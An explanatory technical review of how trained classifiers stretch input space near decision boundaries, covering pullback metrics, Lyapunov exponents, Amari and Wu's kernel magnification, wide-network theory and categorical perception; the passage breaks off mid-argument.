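# How training stretches input space near decision boundaries, and what this means for class separation and robustness

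## How a network stretches and compresses its input space

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list, and the last list holds a score for every class. The lists in between form the network's internal representation of the input. Training adjusts the layers' parameters in small steps until the correct class gets the highest score on most of the training examples.

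Training also changes distances. Two photographs that differ by a given amount in their pixels may end up far apart or very close together in the network's internal representation, depending on where they lie in input space. Several groups of researchers have reported that, after training, a small step across the border between two classes changes the representation far more than an equal step inside a class. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, hypothesize that this happens in any deep network that learns to classify by standard gradient-based training. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, use terms from the physics of chaotic flows to describe ridges of high sensitivity that divide the inputs into regions, one per class. The two groups measure different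 quantities, which can give conflicting results for the same network, so whether a network fits the claim may depend on which quantity a researcher picks.

### Inputs, boundaries and feature maps

The input space is the set of all possible inputs, with one coordinate for each number in the input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $x$ is an input.

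For each class $k$ the network computes a score $z_k(x)$, the logit, and it predicts the class with the highest logit. Most classifiers then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$, which keeps their order. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie:

$$B = \{x : z_i(x) = z_j(x) = \max_k z_k(x) \ \text{for some } i \neq j\}.$$

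The maximum in this formula matters because a tie between the fourth- and fifth-ranked classes changes no prediction, as Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) point out in *Dynamics to decision*. With only two classes, a single logit is enough, and the boundary lies where it equals zero. The boundary usually has one dimension fewer than the input space, so in a two-dimensional input space it is a curve.

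The feature map $\Phi$ maps an input to the activations (output numbers) of a chosen hidden layer. A network has one feature map for each hidden layer.

### The Jacobian and the pullback metric

If the chosen layer has $n$ units, the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the $n \times d$ matrix of derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial \Phi_i / \partial x_j$. It gives the effect of a small input step $v$ on the representation:

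$$\Phi(x + v) - \Phi(x) \approx J(x)\,v.$$

For a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers, Storm and colleagues write the Jacobian as a product, $J = D_L W_L \cdots D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1$. Each $W_\ell$ holds the weights of a layer, and each $D_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of that layer's activation functions at the present input. The weights are the same for every input. Only the slopes vary from place to place, so they account for the whole spatial pattern of stretching. A tanh unit, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, has slope 1 in the middle and almost 0 at either end. It passes small changes on when its own input is near zero and nearly erases them when that input is large. If training places the steep part of many units on a decision boundary, the network stretches the input space there. (Units of the common ReLU type have slope 0 or 1 and nothing between,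 so the Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region, a piece of input space on which the network is exactly linear.)

The pullback metric is the matrix

$$g(x) = J(x)^\top J(x).$$

The pullback metric $g$ assigns to each small input step $v$ the length $\sqrt{v^\top g\, v} = \lVert J v \rVert$, which is the distance the representation moves when the input moves by $v$. It is called a pullback because it carries the straight-line distance between activations back through the feature map to the inputs. Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, describe it as measuring length in units of output change. A small step in a direction to which the layer does not respond has length zero, however large the change looks in pixels.

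### Four ways to turn the metric into one number

The Jacobian $J$ turns a tiny ball of inputs around $x$ into an ellipsoid. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $g$, are the factors by which the ball grows or shrinks along perpendicular directions. Showing how stretching varies across the input space requires reducing these values to one number per point, which can be done in several ways.

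The volume element multiplies all the factors:

$$\sqrt{\det g(x)} = \sigma_1 \sigma_2 \cdots \sigma_d.$$

The hypothesis of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues concerns the factor by which the feature map enlarges a small volume around an input $x$.

Maximal stretching measures only the largest factor, $\sigma_1(x) = \max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \lVert J(x) v \rVert$. Its direction is the input step that moves the representation furthest. Panahi and colleagues ask separately whether this direction points across a nearby boundary and whether the size of the stretching peaks there, because one can be true without the other.

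The finite-time Lyapunov exponent, or FTLE, is a rescaled logarithm of maximal stretching:

$$\lambda_1(x) = \frac{1}{L} \log \sigma_1(x).$$

In the study of chaos, a Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which two nearly identical starting points drift apart over time. In a network, the layers serve as time steps, and the exponent is called "finite-time" because there are only so many layers. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) is positive when the network amplifies some small differences between inputs and negative when it shrinks all of them. If each of ten layers stretched the same direction by a factor of 1.2, maximal stretching would be about 6.2 and the FTLE would be log 1.2, or about 0.18. Within one network, the FTLE and maximal stretching peak at the same inputs, because taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of layers doesn't change which inputs have the highest values.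 A ridge is a curve or surface along which this stretching is higher than on either side.

The root-mean-square stretching, $\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2)/d}$, is an average that describes the effect of a step in a random direction. Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026) use its square in *Beyond Local Linearity*.

If each singular value $\sigma_i$ has an exponent $\lambda_i = \frac{1}{L} \log \sigma_i$, the logarithm of the volume element is $L$ times the sum of these exponents. The FTLE is the largest of them.

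### A worked example

Take two inputs and the feature map

$$\Phi(x_1, x_2) = \left(\tanh(3x_1),\ \tfrac{1}{2}x_2\right),$$

with the decision boundary at $x_1 = 0$. The second input has no bearing on the class. The slope of $\tanh(3x_1)$ is $3\,\mathrm{sech}^2(3x_1)$, so the Jacobian is diagonal, with this slope and $\tfrac{1}{2}$ as its entries.

On the boundary, the Jacobian's diagonal entries are 3 and 0.5. The pullback metric therefore has 9 and 0.25 on its diagonal, and its determinant is 2.25. The volume element is the square root of the determinant, 1.5. At $x_1 = 1$, the first Jacobian entry has fallen from 3 to about 0.030, so the volume element is about 0.015. The map enlarges areas within 0.22 of the boundary and shrinks them everywhere else.

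| Measure | On the boundary ($x_1 = 0$) | Inside a class ($x_1 = 1$) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume element | 1.5 | 0.015 | about 100 |
| Maximal stretching | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| FTLE (one layer) | 1.10 | −0.69 | (difference 1.79) |
| Root-mean-square stretching | 2.15 | 0.35 | about 6 |

Every row peaks on the boundary, but the contrast is 100 by one measure and 6 by another because the direction of maximal stretching changes. On the boundary, the most sensitive direction points across it. Beyond a distance of about 0.51, the slope of the tanh drops below 0.5 and the most sensitive direction becomes $x_2$, which runs parallel to the boundary, so moving along it never changes the class. The value 0.5 in the second row therefore measures stretching in a different direction from the value 3.

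The derivative approximates the effect of a short step well. A step of 0.2 from $x_1 = -0.1$ to $x_1 = 0.1$ moves the representation by 0.58, while a step of the same size from 0.9 to 1.1 moves it by 0.006. The approximation can fail for long steps. From $x_1 = 1$ to $x_1 = -1$, the Jacobian at the starting point predicts a movement of 0.06, but the actual movement is 1.99, because the derivative at a point well inside a class does not reflect the steep part one unit away. Szymkowiak and colleagues measure this gap at a series of step sizes by dividing the actual squared movement, averaged over random directions, by the squared movement that the pullback metric predicts.

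### When volume and single directions disagree

Both kinds of measure peak in the same place in the example, but they can peak in different places. Suppose a network with 1,000 input dimensions stretches one direction tenfold at the boundary and compresses each of the other 999 by 1%. The volume element there is $10 \times 0.99^{999}$, or about 0.0004. At an input deep inside a class, the same network leaves all 1,000 directions unchanged, so the volume element is 1. The maximal stretching is therefore ten times as large at the boundary as in the interior, while the volume element is more than two thousand times smaller.

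The opposite error is also possible. If we change the second coordinate of the worked example from $\tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ to $10x_2$, the $x_2$ direction dominates at every point, so maximal stretching equals 10 everywhere and the ridge disappears. The volume element still falls by a factor of about 100 between the boundary and $x_1 = 1$, because the constant 10 multiplies both values. In both cases, the quantity of interest is the stretching along the direction that crosses the boundary, $\lVert J\mathbf{n} \rVert$, where $\mathbf{n}$ is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. Computing it requires knowing the boundary's location and orientation, which are easy to find in two dimensions but laborious to find in 3,072.

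Both problems also arise in actual networks. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) studies classifiers in which a continuous flow replaces the separate layers. In two of its examples, the largest exponent forms a ridge on the decision boundary. In one of them, the smallest exponent is positive and peaks there too, so the flow spreads neighbouring points apart in every direction. In the other, the smallest exponent is negative and is lowest on the boundary, so the flow pushes points apart along one direction and pulls them together along another. This contraction cancels part of the stretching in the volume element, and a strong enough contraction would cancel all of it.

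Volumes are also hard to interpret in high dimensions. Many of these studies use small digit images with 784 pixels, and with that many inputs, stretching every direction by 0.3 per cent multiplies the volume element by about ten. A high peak in the volume element can therefore come from a large stretch in one direction or tiny stretches in hundreds of directions, and the volume element alone doesn't show which.

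### Layers with fewer units than inputs

The volume element is useful only if the chosen layer has at least as many units as the input has dimensions, but Szymkowiak and colleagues note that essentially all image encoders produce fewer features than there are pixel values. The largest network in the experiments of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, a 34-layer ResNet image classifier, maps 3,072 input numbers to 512 units in its last hidden layer. At every input, at least 2,560 independent directions therefore leave these units unchanged to first order. This makes the determinant of the metric zero everywhere, so the volume element can't show where the network stretches or compresses its input space.

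Multiplying only the non-zero singular values gives the factor by which the map enlarges a small 512-dimensional patch perpendicular to the directions it ignores. Benfenati and Marta (2022) give the formal basis for this in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*. Under a singular metric, two different inputs are at distance zero if a path connects them along which the output stays constant. Benfenati and Marta treat inputs at distance zero from each other as one point and prove that, under suitable conditions on the layers, the resulting space is smooth and has a proper metric.

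The ignored directions may differ from one input to the next, so the repaired quantity at two inputs can refer to differently oriented patches. The two values are also comparable only if they are products of the same number of non-zero factors. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues checked this number for their network and found 512 non-zero values at the inputs they examined.

The product of the singular values can also become too small for a computer to represent. A product of 784 factors of 0.4 is about $10^{-312}$, at the edge of what standard 64-bit numbers can hold. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues therefore add up the logarithms of the singular values. They advise against discarding the smallest values, since that could erase the peak they were looking for. Memory is also a constraint, as computing the exact volume element at a single input took more than 80 gigabytes for a 50-layer ResNet. Maximal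 stretching is much easier to compute because it doesn't require storing the full Jacobian. Power iteration starts from a random direction $v$, computes $Jv$ and then $J^\top(Jv)$, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each round turns $v$ further towards the most sensitive direction. Bond and colleagues use a version that finds several leading directions at once.

### Where in the network one measures

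In these formulas, $\Phi$ can also be the logits or the probabilities instead of a hidden layer, but the measured stretching depends on which is used. Suppose the classifier in the worked example uses the first hidden coordinate as its logit, $z = \tanh(3x_1)$, and converts it into the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. At the hidden layer, maximal stretching is 6 times as high on the boundary as at $x_1 = 1$. At the logit the ratio is about 100, because the logit does not depend on $x_2$. At the probability it is about 129, because the conversion flattens large logits a little more. The boundary and the location of the peak are the same in all three cases, though in other networks the choice of layer can move the peak off the boundary.

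If we double all activations in the last hidden layer and halve its outgoing weights, every prediction stays the same, but every singular value of the Jacobian at that layer doubles and a 784-dimensional volume element grows by a factor of $2^{784}$. The raw size of hidden-layer stretching is therefore of little use for comparing two networks, but comparing the stretching at different inputs within one network is informative. Logit measurements are also partly arbitrary, because adding the same function of $x$ to all logits changes their Jacobian but none of the probabilities.

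Probabilities avoid both problems, but there the straight-line distance is harder to defend. It counts a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 the same as a rise from 0.01 to 0.02, although the second doubles the odds of a rare event. As Bond and colleagues remark, the Euclidean distance on the output is a modelling choice, and any other positive-definite matrix $H$ can take its place in $J^\top H J$. The Fisher information does this for probabilities by dividing by $p_k$:

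$$F(x) = \sum_k \frac{1}{p_k(x)}\, \nabla p_k(x)\, \nabla p_k(x)^\top.$$

It measures how much the predicted class distribution changes when the input changes slightly. It is also a pullback metric, but it uses a different measure of distance between outputs.

### Attacks, distances and training regimes

The arguments about robustness involve adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker's task as finding a small, specific change that moves the input to the decision boundary.

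The boundary distance of an input $x$ is the length of the smallest change that alters the predicted class, $\min \lVert r \rVert$ over all $r$ for which $x + r$ and $x$ get different labels. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that this distance equals $|w^\top x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$ for a linear classifier with score $w^\top x + b$. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large deep networks, so search methods return an upper bound.

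The theory of how stretching arises depends on a distinction between two regimes of training. In the lazy regime, which Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, the parameters move so little that the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation in the parameters (not in the inputs) at the starting point. The hidden representation and the stretching of input space at the hidden layers therefore stay almost as they were before training.

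In the feature-learning regime, training changes the hidden representation, so the pattern of stretching can come to depend on the labels. Very wide networks often train in the lazy regime, but width alone does not force them to. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) emphasizes that other infinite-width limits exist and can outperform the lazy one.

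## Theory: kernels reshaped by hand and networks before training

Before the measurements on deep networks, Amari and Wu (1999), in *Improving support vector machine classifiers by modifying kernel functions*, modified support vector machines by hand to magnify the space near the decision boundary. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues took their hypothesis about neural networks from this proposal. They also worked out the metric of an untrained network, which gives a baseline for judging any later change.

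### Kernels and support vector machines

A support vector machine separates two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, with a flat surface in feature space. Its score is $f(x) = w \cdot \Phi(x) + b$, and the sign of $f$ is the prediction. Many flat surfaces may separate the training examples, and the fitting procedure picks the one with the widest margin, $2/\lVert w \rVert$, which is the width of the empty strip between the classes. Only the examples at the edge of this strip (or inside it, if the classes overlap) affect the solution. They are the support vectors $x_i$, and the score is a weighted sum over them:

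$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, y_i\, K(x_i, x) + b, \qquad K(x, x') = \Phi(x) \cdot \Phi(x'),$$

with positive weights $a_i$ that come out of the fit. The function $K$ is the kernel. In practice one chooses $K$ directly and never computes $\Phi$, which may have infinitely many coordinates. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel of width $s$,

$$K(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / 2s^2}.$$

The pullback metric doesn't require $\Phi$ either. Amari and Wu show that it follows from the kernel by differentiating once in each argument:

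$$g_{ij}(x) = \left. \frac{\partial^2 K(x, x')}{\partial x_i\, \partial x'_j} \right|_{x' = x}.$$

### Amari and Wu's method

Amari and Wu wanted to separate the classes more widely in feature space. Enlarging the whole space doesn't help, because a smaller $w$ cancels the enlargement. They reasoned that only the region near the boundary should be enlarged, so that examples on opposite sides move apart relative to everything else.

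The location of the boundary is unknown before training, so the method has two steps. The first is to fit a support vector machine with an ordinary kernel $K$. Its support vectors lie mostly near the boundary and serve as markers for it. The second step is to fit again with the kernel

$$\tilde K(x, x') = h(x)\, h(x')\, K(x, x'), \qquad h(x) = \sum_i a_i\, e^{-\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2 / 2t^2},$$

where $h$ is a sum of Gaussian bumps of width $t$, one on each support vector.

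The new kernel belongs to the feature map $h\Phi$, whose Jacobian is $hJ + \Phi \nabla h^\top$. Multiplying this matrix by its own transpose gives

$$\tilde g = h^2 g + \lVert \Phi \rVert^2\, \nabla h \nabla h^\top + h \left( J^\top \Phi\, \nabla h^\top + \nabla h\, \Phi^\top J \right).$$

For a Gaussian kernel, $\lVert \Phi(x) \rVert^2 = K(x, x) = 1$ at every input. A vector of constant length can only move at right angles to itself, so $J^\top \Phi = 0$ and the last term vanishes. The original metric is $g = I/s^2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves

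$$\tilde g = \frac{h^2}{s^2}\, I + \nabla h \nabla h^\top.$$

The first term enlarges all directions equally wherever $h$ is large. The second adds stretching along the direction in which $h$ changes fastest. The second term disappears at the top of a bump, where the gradient is zero, so it can shift the peak of the stretching away from the support vector.

One dimension is enough to see this. With a single support vector at 0, weight 1 and $s = 1$, the stretching is

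$$\sqrt{\tilde g(x)} = e^{-x^2/2t^2} \sqrt{1 + x^2/t^4}.$$

| Distance from the support vector | Stretching, $t = 1$ | Stretching, $t = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.003 |

With bump width 1, the stretching is highest at the support vector and falls off on both sides. With bump width 0.5, it has two peaks, at $x = \pm\sqrt{3}/4 \approx \pm 0.43$, with a dip at the support vector between them.

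In $d$ dimensions, the volume element contains $d$ factors of $h$ but only one gradient term. Amari and Wu find that the volume element peaks at an isolated support vector if $t \geq s/\sqrt{d}$ and on a shell around it if $t$ is smaller. They recommend setting $t$ to about $s/\sqrt{d}$, which also keeps the magnification local. Maximal stretching follows the one-dimensional formula in any number of dimensions, so it peaks at the support vector only if $t \geq s$. In two dimensions with the recommended $t$, the volume element is highest at the support vector, but maximal stretching is highest half a kernel width away, where it is 1.10 times its value at the support vector.

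### How much the method helps

Amari and Wu tested the method on 100 random points in a square, with the curve $y = \sin(\pi x)$ as the true boundary. They fixed the kernel width at 0.4, the best value for the unmodified classifier, so that a better width could not explain any gain. They measured error as the share of the square between the true boundary and the fitted one.

| Classifier | Error | Support vectors |
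|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 8.0% | 24 |
| Bump width 0.1 | 7.2% | 54 |
| Bump width 0.25 | 4.2% | 17 |
| Bump width 0.5 | 7.7% | 22 |

The error almost halved at a width of 0.25, close to the recommended 0.28. Maps of the volume element fit the geometric account. The narrowest bumps magnified isolated spots, the widest magnified the whole square, and the middle width produced a rough band along the boundary.

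The second test was much less convincing. It used medical records from the Wisconsin breast cancer data, with 200 cases for training and 200 for testing. The best bump width reduced the errors from 9 to 7, but the recommended width increased them to 11. A difference of two cases in 200 could easily be chance, and Amari and Wu compared the three widths on the same test cases, which tends to overstate how well the best one works.

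It's also unclear whether magnification itself produced the gain on the sine curve. If we leave the offset $b$ aside, the refitted score has the form $\tilde f(x) = h(x)\, G(x)$, where $G$ is a combination of the same Gaussian functions as in the first fit. Because $h$ is positive, the new boundary is where $G = 0$, so both fits have the same family of boundaries available. The condition on the training examples changes, because the requirement $y_i \tilde f(x_i) \geq 1$ becomes $y_i G(x_i) \geq 1/h(x_i)$, which is lenient near the old boundary and strict far from it. One can describe the method as stretching space or as changing how large a score each example must reach, and an improvement in accuracy isn't evidence for the first description over the second.

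### Later variants

Wu and Amari (2002), in *Conformal Transformation of Kernel Functions*, extended the method to polynomial kernels and tested it on two artificial data sets. They found it most effective for correcting bad kernels. According to *Conformal Transformation of Kernels* by Rădulescu (Lăzărescu), Băicoianu and Mihai (2024), their version drops the weights $a_i$ from $h$ to avoid counting the training data twice. It also gives each bump its own width, based on the distances to neighbouring support vectors, because support vectors are often unevenly spaced.

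In *A geometric method to improve the performance of the support vector machine*, Williams, Li and colleagues replaced the sum of bumps with the factor $h(x) = e^{-\kappa f(x)^2}$, where $f$ is the score from the first fit and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. This $h$ equals 1 on the fitted boundary and decreases on both sides, so gaps between support vectors no longer leave gaps in the magnified band. With a Gaussian kernel, the metric on the boundary does not change, and the contrast comes from shrinking the rest of the space. A large $\kappa$ brings back the double peak, because $h$ then acts as a narrow bump across the boundary.

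*Diversifying Support Vector Machines for Boosting using Kernel Perturbation* (2017) describes two other versions, both by Wu and Chang, that deal with unequal class sizes. One keeps the resolution higher on the side of the rarer class, and the other centres the magnification on an estimated boundary closer to the common class.

Rădulescu and colleagues also tested the method more broadly by sorting Reuters news articles by topic. Modified kernels did better than the originals in 60 per cent of cases for a linear kernel, 84 per cent for a Gaussian kernel and 80 per cent for a variant based on the angle between documents. The improvements were again largest for kernels that suited the task poorly. Mandilara, Papadopoulos and Syvridis (2025), in *Learning kernels with quantum optical circuits*, adapted the method to kernels computed by a quantum device. They conclude that there is no universal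 recipe for $h$, and that the benefit depends heavily on the problem and is largest for patterns with structure at several spatial scales. In their simulations, the best bumps were about half as wide as the kernel. At that width, the volume element for an isolated bump in two dimensions is largest a quarter of a kernel width from the support vector, so good results don't seem to require a peak exactly on it.

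### Kernels that stretch every place equally

The unmodified Gaussian kernel stretches the input space by $1/s$ in every direction at every point. Burges (1999), in the book chapter *Geometry and Invariance in Kernel Based Methods*, proved the general version of this, which Zavatone-Veth and colleagues use as a reference point. Any translation-invariant kernel, meaning one of the form $K(x, x') = k(\lVert x - x' \rVert^2)$, induces a flat and constant metric. To see why, expand the squared distance between two nearby inputs in feature space:

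$$\lVert \Phi(x + v) - \Phi(x) \rVert^2 = 2k(0) - 2k(\lVert v \rVert^2) \approx -2k'(0)\, \lVert v \rVert^2.$$

The position $x$ has dropped out. The metric is $-2k'(0)\, I$ at every input, and for the Gaussian kernel this equals $I/s^2$.

A feature map can be nonlinear even when its metric is flat. Amari and Wu point out that the input space can still be bent inside the feature space, as a rolled-up sheet of paper is bent although distances along the paper haven't changed. This bending allows a flat surface in feature space to cut the inputs along a curve. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel can therefore draw a complicated boundary accurately without extra stretching there. The sine-curve classifier had an error of 8 per cent without extra stretching.

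A kernel method can also learn features while stretching input space the same way at every point. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues analyse a method that Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It replaces the squared distance in the kernel with $(x - x')^\top M (x - x')$. After each fit, it sets $M$ to the average of $\nabla f \nabla f^\top$ over the training examples and fits again. This gives more weight to input directions that affect the score and less to the others. The resulting metric is $-2k'(0)\, M$, which depends on the task but is the same at every input. The method matched the performance of fully connected networks on simple image data and tabular data.

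### Infinitely wide random networks

A neural network's hidden layer also defines a kernel, the inner product of the activations at two inputs. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues consider one hidden layer of $n$ units with

$$\Phi_j(x) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\, \phi(w_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi'(w_j \cdot x + b_j)^2\, w_j w_j^\top,$$

where $\phi$ is a smooth activation function. Each unit stretches the input space along its own weight vector, in proportion to its slope at $x$.

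Before training, the weights are random. In the usual set-up they come from a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and the biases from one with variance $\zeta^2$. As the number of units grows, the average over units approaches its expected value. The distribution of weights looks the same after any rotation of the input space, so the expected metric can't single out any direction except the one from the origin to $x$. The result is

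$$g(x) = m\, I + 2m'\, x x^\top, \qquad m = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi'(z)^2\right],$$

where $z$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2 \lVert x \rVert^2 + \zeta^2$, and $m'$ is the derivative of $m$ with respect to $\lVert x \rVert^2$. The stretching is $\sqrt{m}$ in all directions perpendicular to $x$ and $\sqrt{m + 2\lVert x \rVert^2 m'}$ along $x$. Both factors, and therefore the volume element, depend on the input only through its norm $\lVert x \rVert$.

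With two inputs, $\sigma = 1$, no biases and the S-shaped activation $\phi(z) = \mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt 2)$, which resembles tanh, the stretching at the origin is 0.80 in every direction. At distance 2, it is 0.46 along the circle around the origin and 0.15 directly outwards, because larger inputs push more units onto the flat parts of their activation curves. The volume element falls from 0.64 to 0.07. The labels do not enter the formula, so this pattern is the same however they are assigned. Even if the true boundary were a circle around the origin, the volume element would peak at its centre.

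In an untrained network of finite width, the random weights and biases break the symmetry. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show that, for the same activation function and two-dimensional inputs, the squared volume element is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one for each pair of hidden units. Each bump is centred at the point where both units receive zero input. The formula resembles Amari and Wu's construction, except that the centres are random instead of being fixed by the support vectors. Training can build a ridge only by changing the weights and biases that set the position, shape and scale of the bumps.

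### Why lazy training keeps the symmetry

A very wide network can fit its training data without moving the bumps noticeably. If the output is a plain weighted sum of the activations $\Phi_j$ above, so that the factor $1/\sqrt n$ enters only once, each unit's weights need to change only by order $1/\sqrt n$. These $n$ small changes add up to a finite change in the output, but the metric is an average over units, so its change vanishes as $n$ grows. Zavatone-Veth, Rubinfien and Pehlevan (2022), in *Training shapes the curvature of shallow neural network representations*, conclude that infinitely wide networks in this scaling learn no features. The initial kernel still describes the hidden representation after training, which therefore remains as symmetric as it was at the start.

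The neural tangent kernel describes how the outputs of a lazy network change during training. Its metric has a different formula, but its volume element also depends only on the norm of the input. Deeper networks with random Gaussian weights have the same symmetry.

The result concerns the hidden representation. The score, or logit, is a weighted combination of the hidden units, and its slope can vary across the input space in a way that depends on the labels. A lazily trained classifier can therefore have a ridge at the logit but none at the hidden layer, as can a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. The argument does not cover infinite-width limits in which the network learns features.

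### A correction for finite width

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues use Bayesian neural networks to go beyond the lazy regime analytically. Bayesian inference uses the training data to turn a prior distribution over the weights into a posterior distribution, so they don't have to follow training through time. For a wide network, the posterior differs only slightly from the infinite-width case, so they can calculate the difference as a series in $1/n$.

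They obtain an explicit formula for a network with quadratic activation, no biases and a single training example, an input $x_a$ with target $y_a$ that the network must reproduce exactly. Let $\bar g$ be the infinite-width metric and $c$ the cosine of the angle between a test input $x$ and the training input. The average volume element under the posterior then satisfies

$$\frac{\langle \sqrt{\det g} \rangle}{\sqrt{\det \bar g}} \approx 1 + \frac{1}{n} \left( \frac{y_a^2}{\lVert x_a \rVert^4} - 1 \right) \left( 1 + (d+2)\,c^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}\, c^4 \right).$$

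(The paper prints a plus sign before the last term, but the general expression in its appendix gives a minus. Its main text also states the condition for expansion the wrong way round.)

The last bracket is always positive, so the sign of the correction depends on the first one. The quantity $\lVert x_a \rVert^4$ is the average squared output at $x_a$ under the prior. If the squared target is larger than this, the network must produce an unusually large output, so the posterior gives more probability to weights with strong responses and steep slopes at $x_a$, and the volume element grows. If the squared target is smaller, the volume element shrinks. The effect is strongest for inputs parallel to the training input and weakest for those perpendicular to it.

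Zavatone-Veth and colleagues illustrate the formula with the input $(1, 1)$ and target 0, one of the four points of the exclusive-or (XOR) task. Here the first bracket equals −1. For 100 hidden units, the volume element shrinks by about 3.7 per cent along the line $x_1 = x_2$ and by 1 per cent perpendicular to it. If the target for the same input were 3, the volume element would instead expand by about 4.6 and 1.3 per cent, respectively.

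The calculation shows that fitting data can break the rotational symmetry, but it has almost no bearing on decision boundaries, because a single example does not define two classes. The direction of the change depends on the size of the target relative to the input. The relative change is the same at $x$, at $10x$ and at $-x$, so it can't form a ridge at a particular distance from the example. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues call the setting far removed from realistic architectures and data sets.

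Gradient descent in networks that learn features is harder to analyse. The standard solvable case is the deep linear network, which has no activation functions. Its Jacobian is the same product of weight matrices at every input, so the metric is the same across input space whatever the network learns. The evidence that feature learning breaks the symmetry in favour of decision boundaries comes from numerical experiments, reported in *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

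## Theory: why a good classifier should be most sensitive between classes

The calculations for wide networks show that fitting data can change how a hidden layer stretches its input space, but they don't explain why training should stretch the space more near decision boundaries. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) offer a reason in *Category learning in deep neural networks*. They work out which hidden representation would work best for a noisy classifier, rather than following the training process. They first developed the argument to explain a finding about perception in humans and other animals.

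### Categorical perception

In 1957, Liberman and colleagues played American listeners artificial syllables that changed in even steps from /ba/ to /da/. The listeners could tell a /ba/ from a /da/ more easily than one /ba/ from another, even when the physical difference was the same. Psychologists call this pattern categorical perception. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal review similar results in *Categorical Perception* (2021) for musical intervals, colours between blue and green, faces morphed from Kennedy to Clinton, and animals.

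Experimenters usually combine an identification test, in which people name each stimulus, with a discrimination test, in which they tell stimuli apart. Perception counts as categorical when the names people give predict which stimuli they can tell apart. According to *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks*, consonants fit this pattern more reliably than vowels, and listeners can still hear some differences within a category. Learned categories seem to affect discrimination. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* recounts that English speakers distinguish colours better across the border between green and blue, while speakers of Berinmo do better across the borders between their own language's colour categories.

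Researchers dispute whether the senses themselves become sharper at a category boundary. In a common speech test, the listener hears three sounds and judges whether the third matches the first or the second, which requires remembering the earlier sounds. In an easier test, the listener hears one of two fixed sounds and reports which it was. *Grouping in object recognition* reports that in the easier test the smallest detectable difference is much smaller and no longer depends on where the category boundaries lie. *The myth of categorical perception* (McMurray, 2022) concludes from 50 years of work that the effect in speech is an artefact of task demands and that people encode sound largely continuously.

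The evidence on colour is similar. *The Categorisation of Non-Categorical Colours* reports no improvement in discrimination thresholds at category boundaries. An earlier study found stronger early brain responses to changes between light and dark blue in Greek speakers, whose language has a basic word for each. *Cognition does not automatically influence perception* (Martinovic, Delov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Russian speakers, who also have two such words, and found no reliable difference in these responses between blue and green. Across its three experiments, the early responses varied with contrast and adaptation to it.

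Results from later stages of processing are more favourable. Raizada and Poldrack, whose work *How learning to abstract shapes neural sound representations* describes, played pairs of syllables to people in a brain scanner. Pairs that crossed the /ba/–/da/ boundary produced larger responses in the supramarginal gyrus, a region of the parietal lobe, but there was little such amplification in low-level auditory areas. *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning* reports on two monkeys that learned to sort cats from dogs. In the visual area TE, responses to different classes grew less alike and responses within a class grew more alike, while the area TEO did not change. (This comparison concerns whole classes, so it doesn't show where between them the sensitivity rose.)

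Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory concerns the last layer before a decision, so unchanged early responses don't contradict it. The classic listening tests are weak evidence for it, because a listener who remembers labels would show the same peak in discrimination even if the sensory representation weren't stretched.

### Splitting the training loss

In the theory, an input $s$ belongs to class $y$ with probability $P(y|s)$. The last hidden layer responds with an activity $r$, which includes some random noise, and the output stage turns $r$ into estimated class probabilities $g_y(r)$. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is $-\ln g_y(r)$ for the correct class $y$. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that its average over inputs, labels and noise is a sum of three terms:

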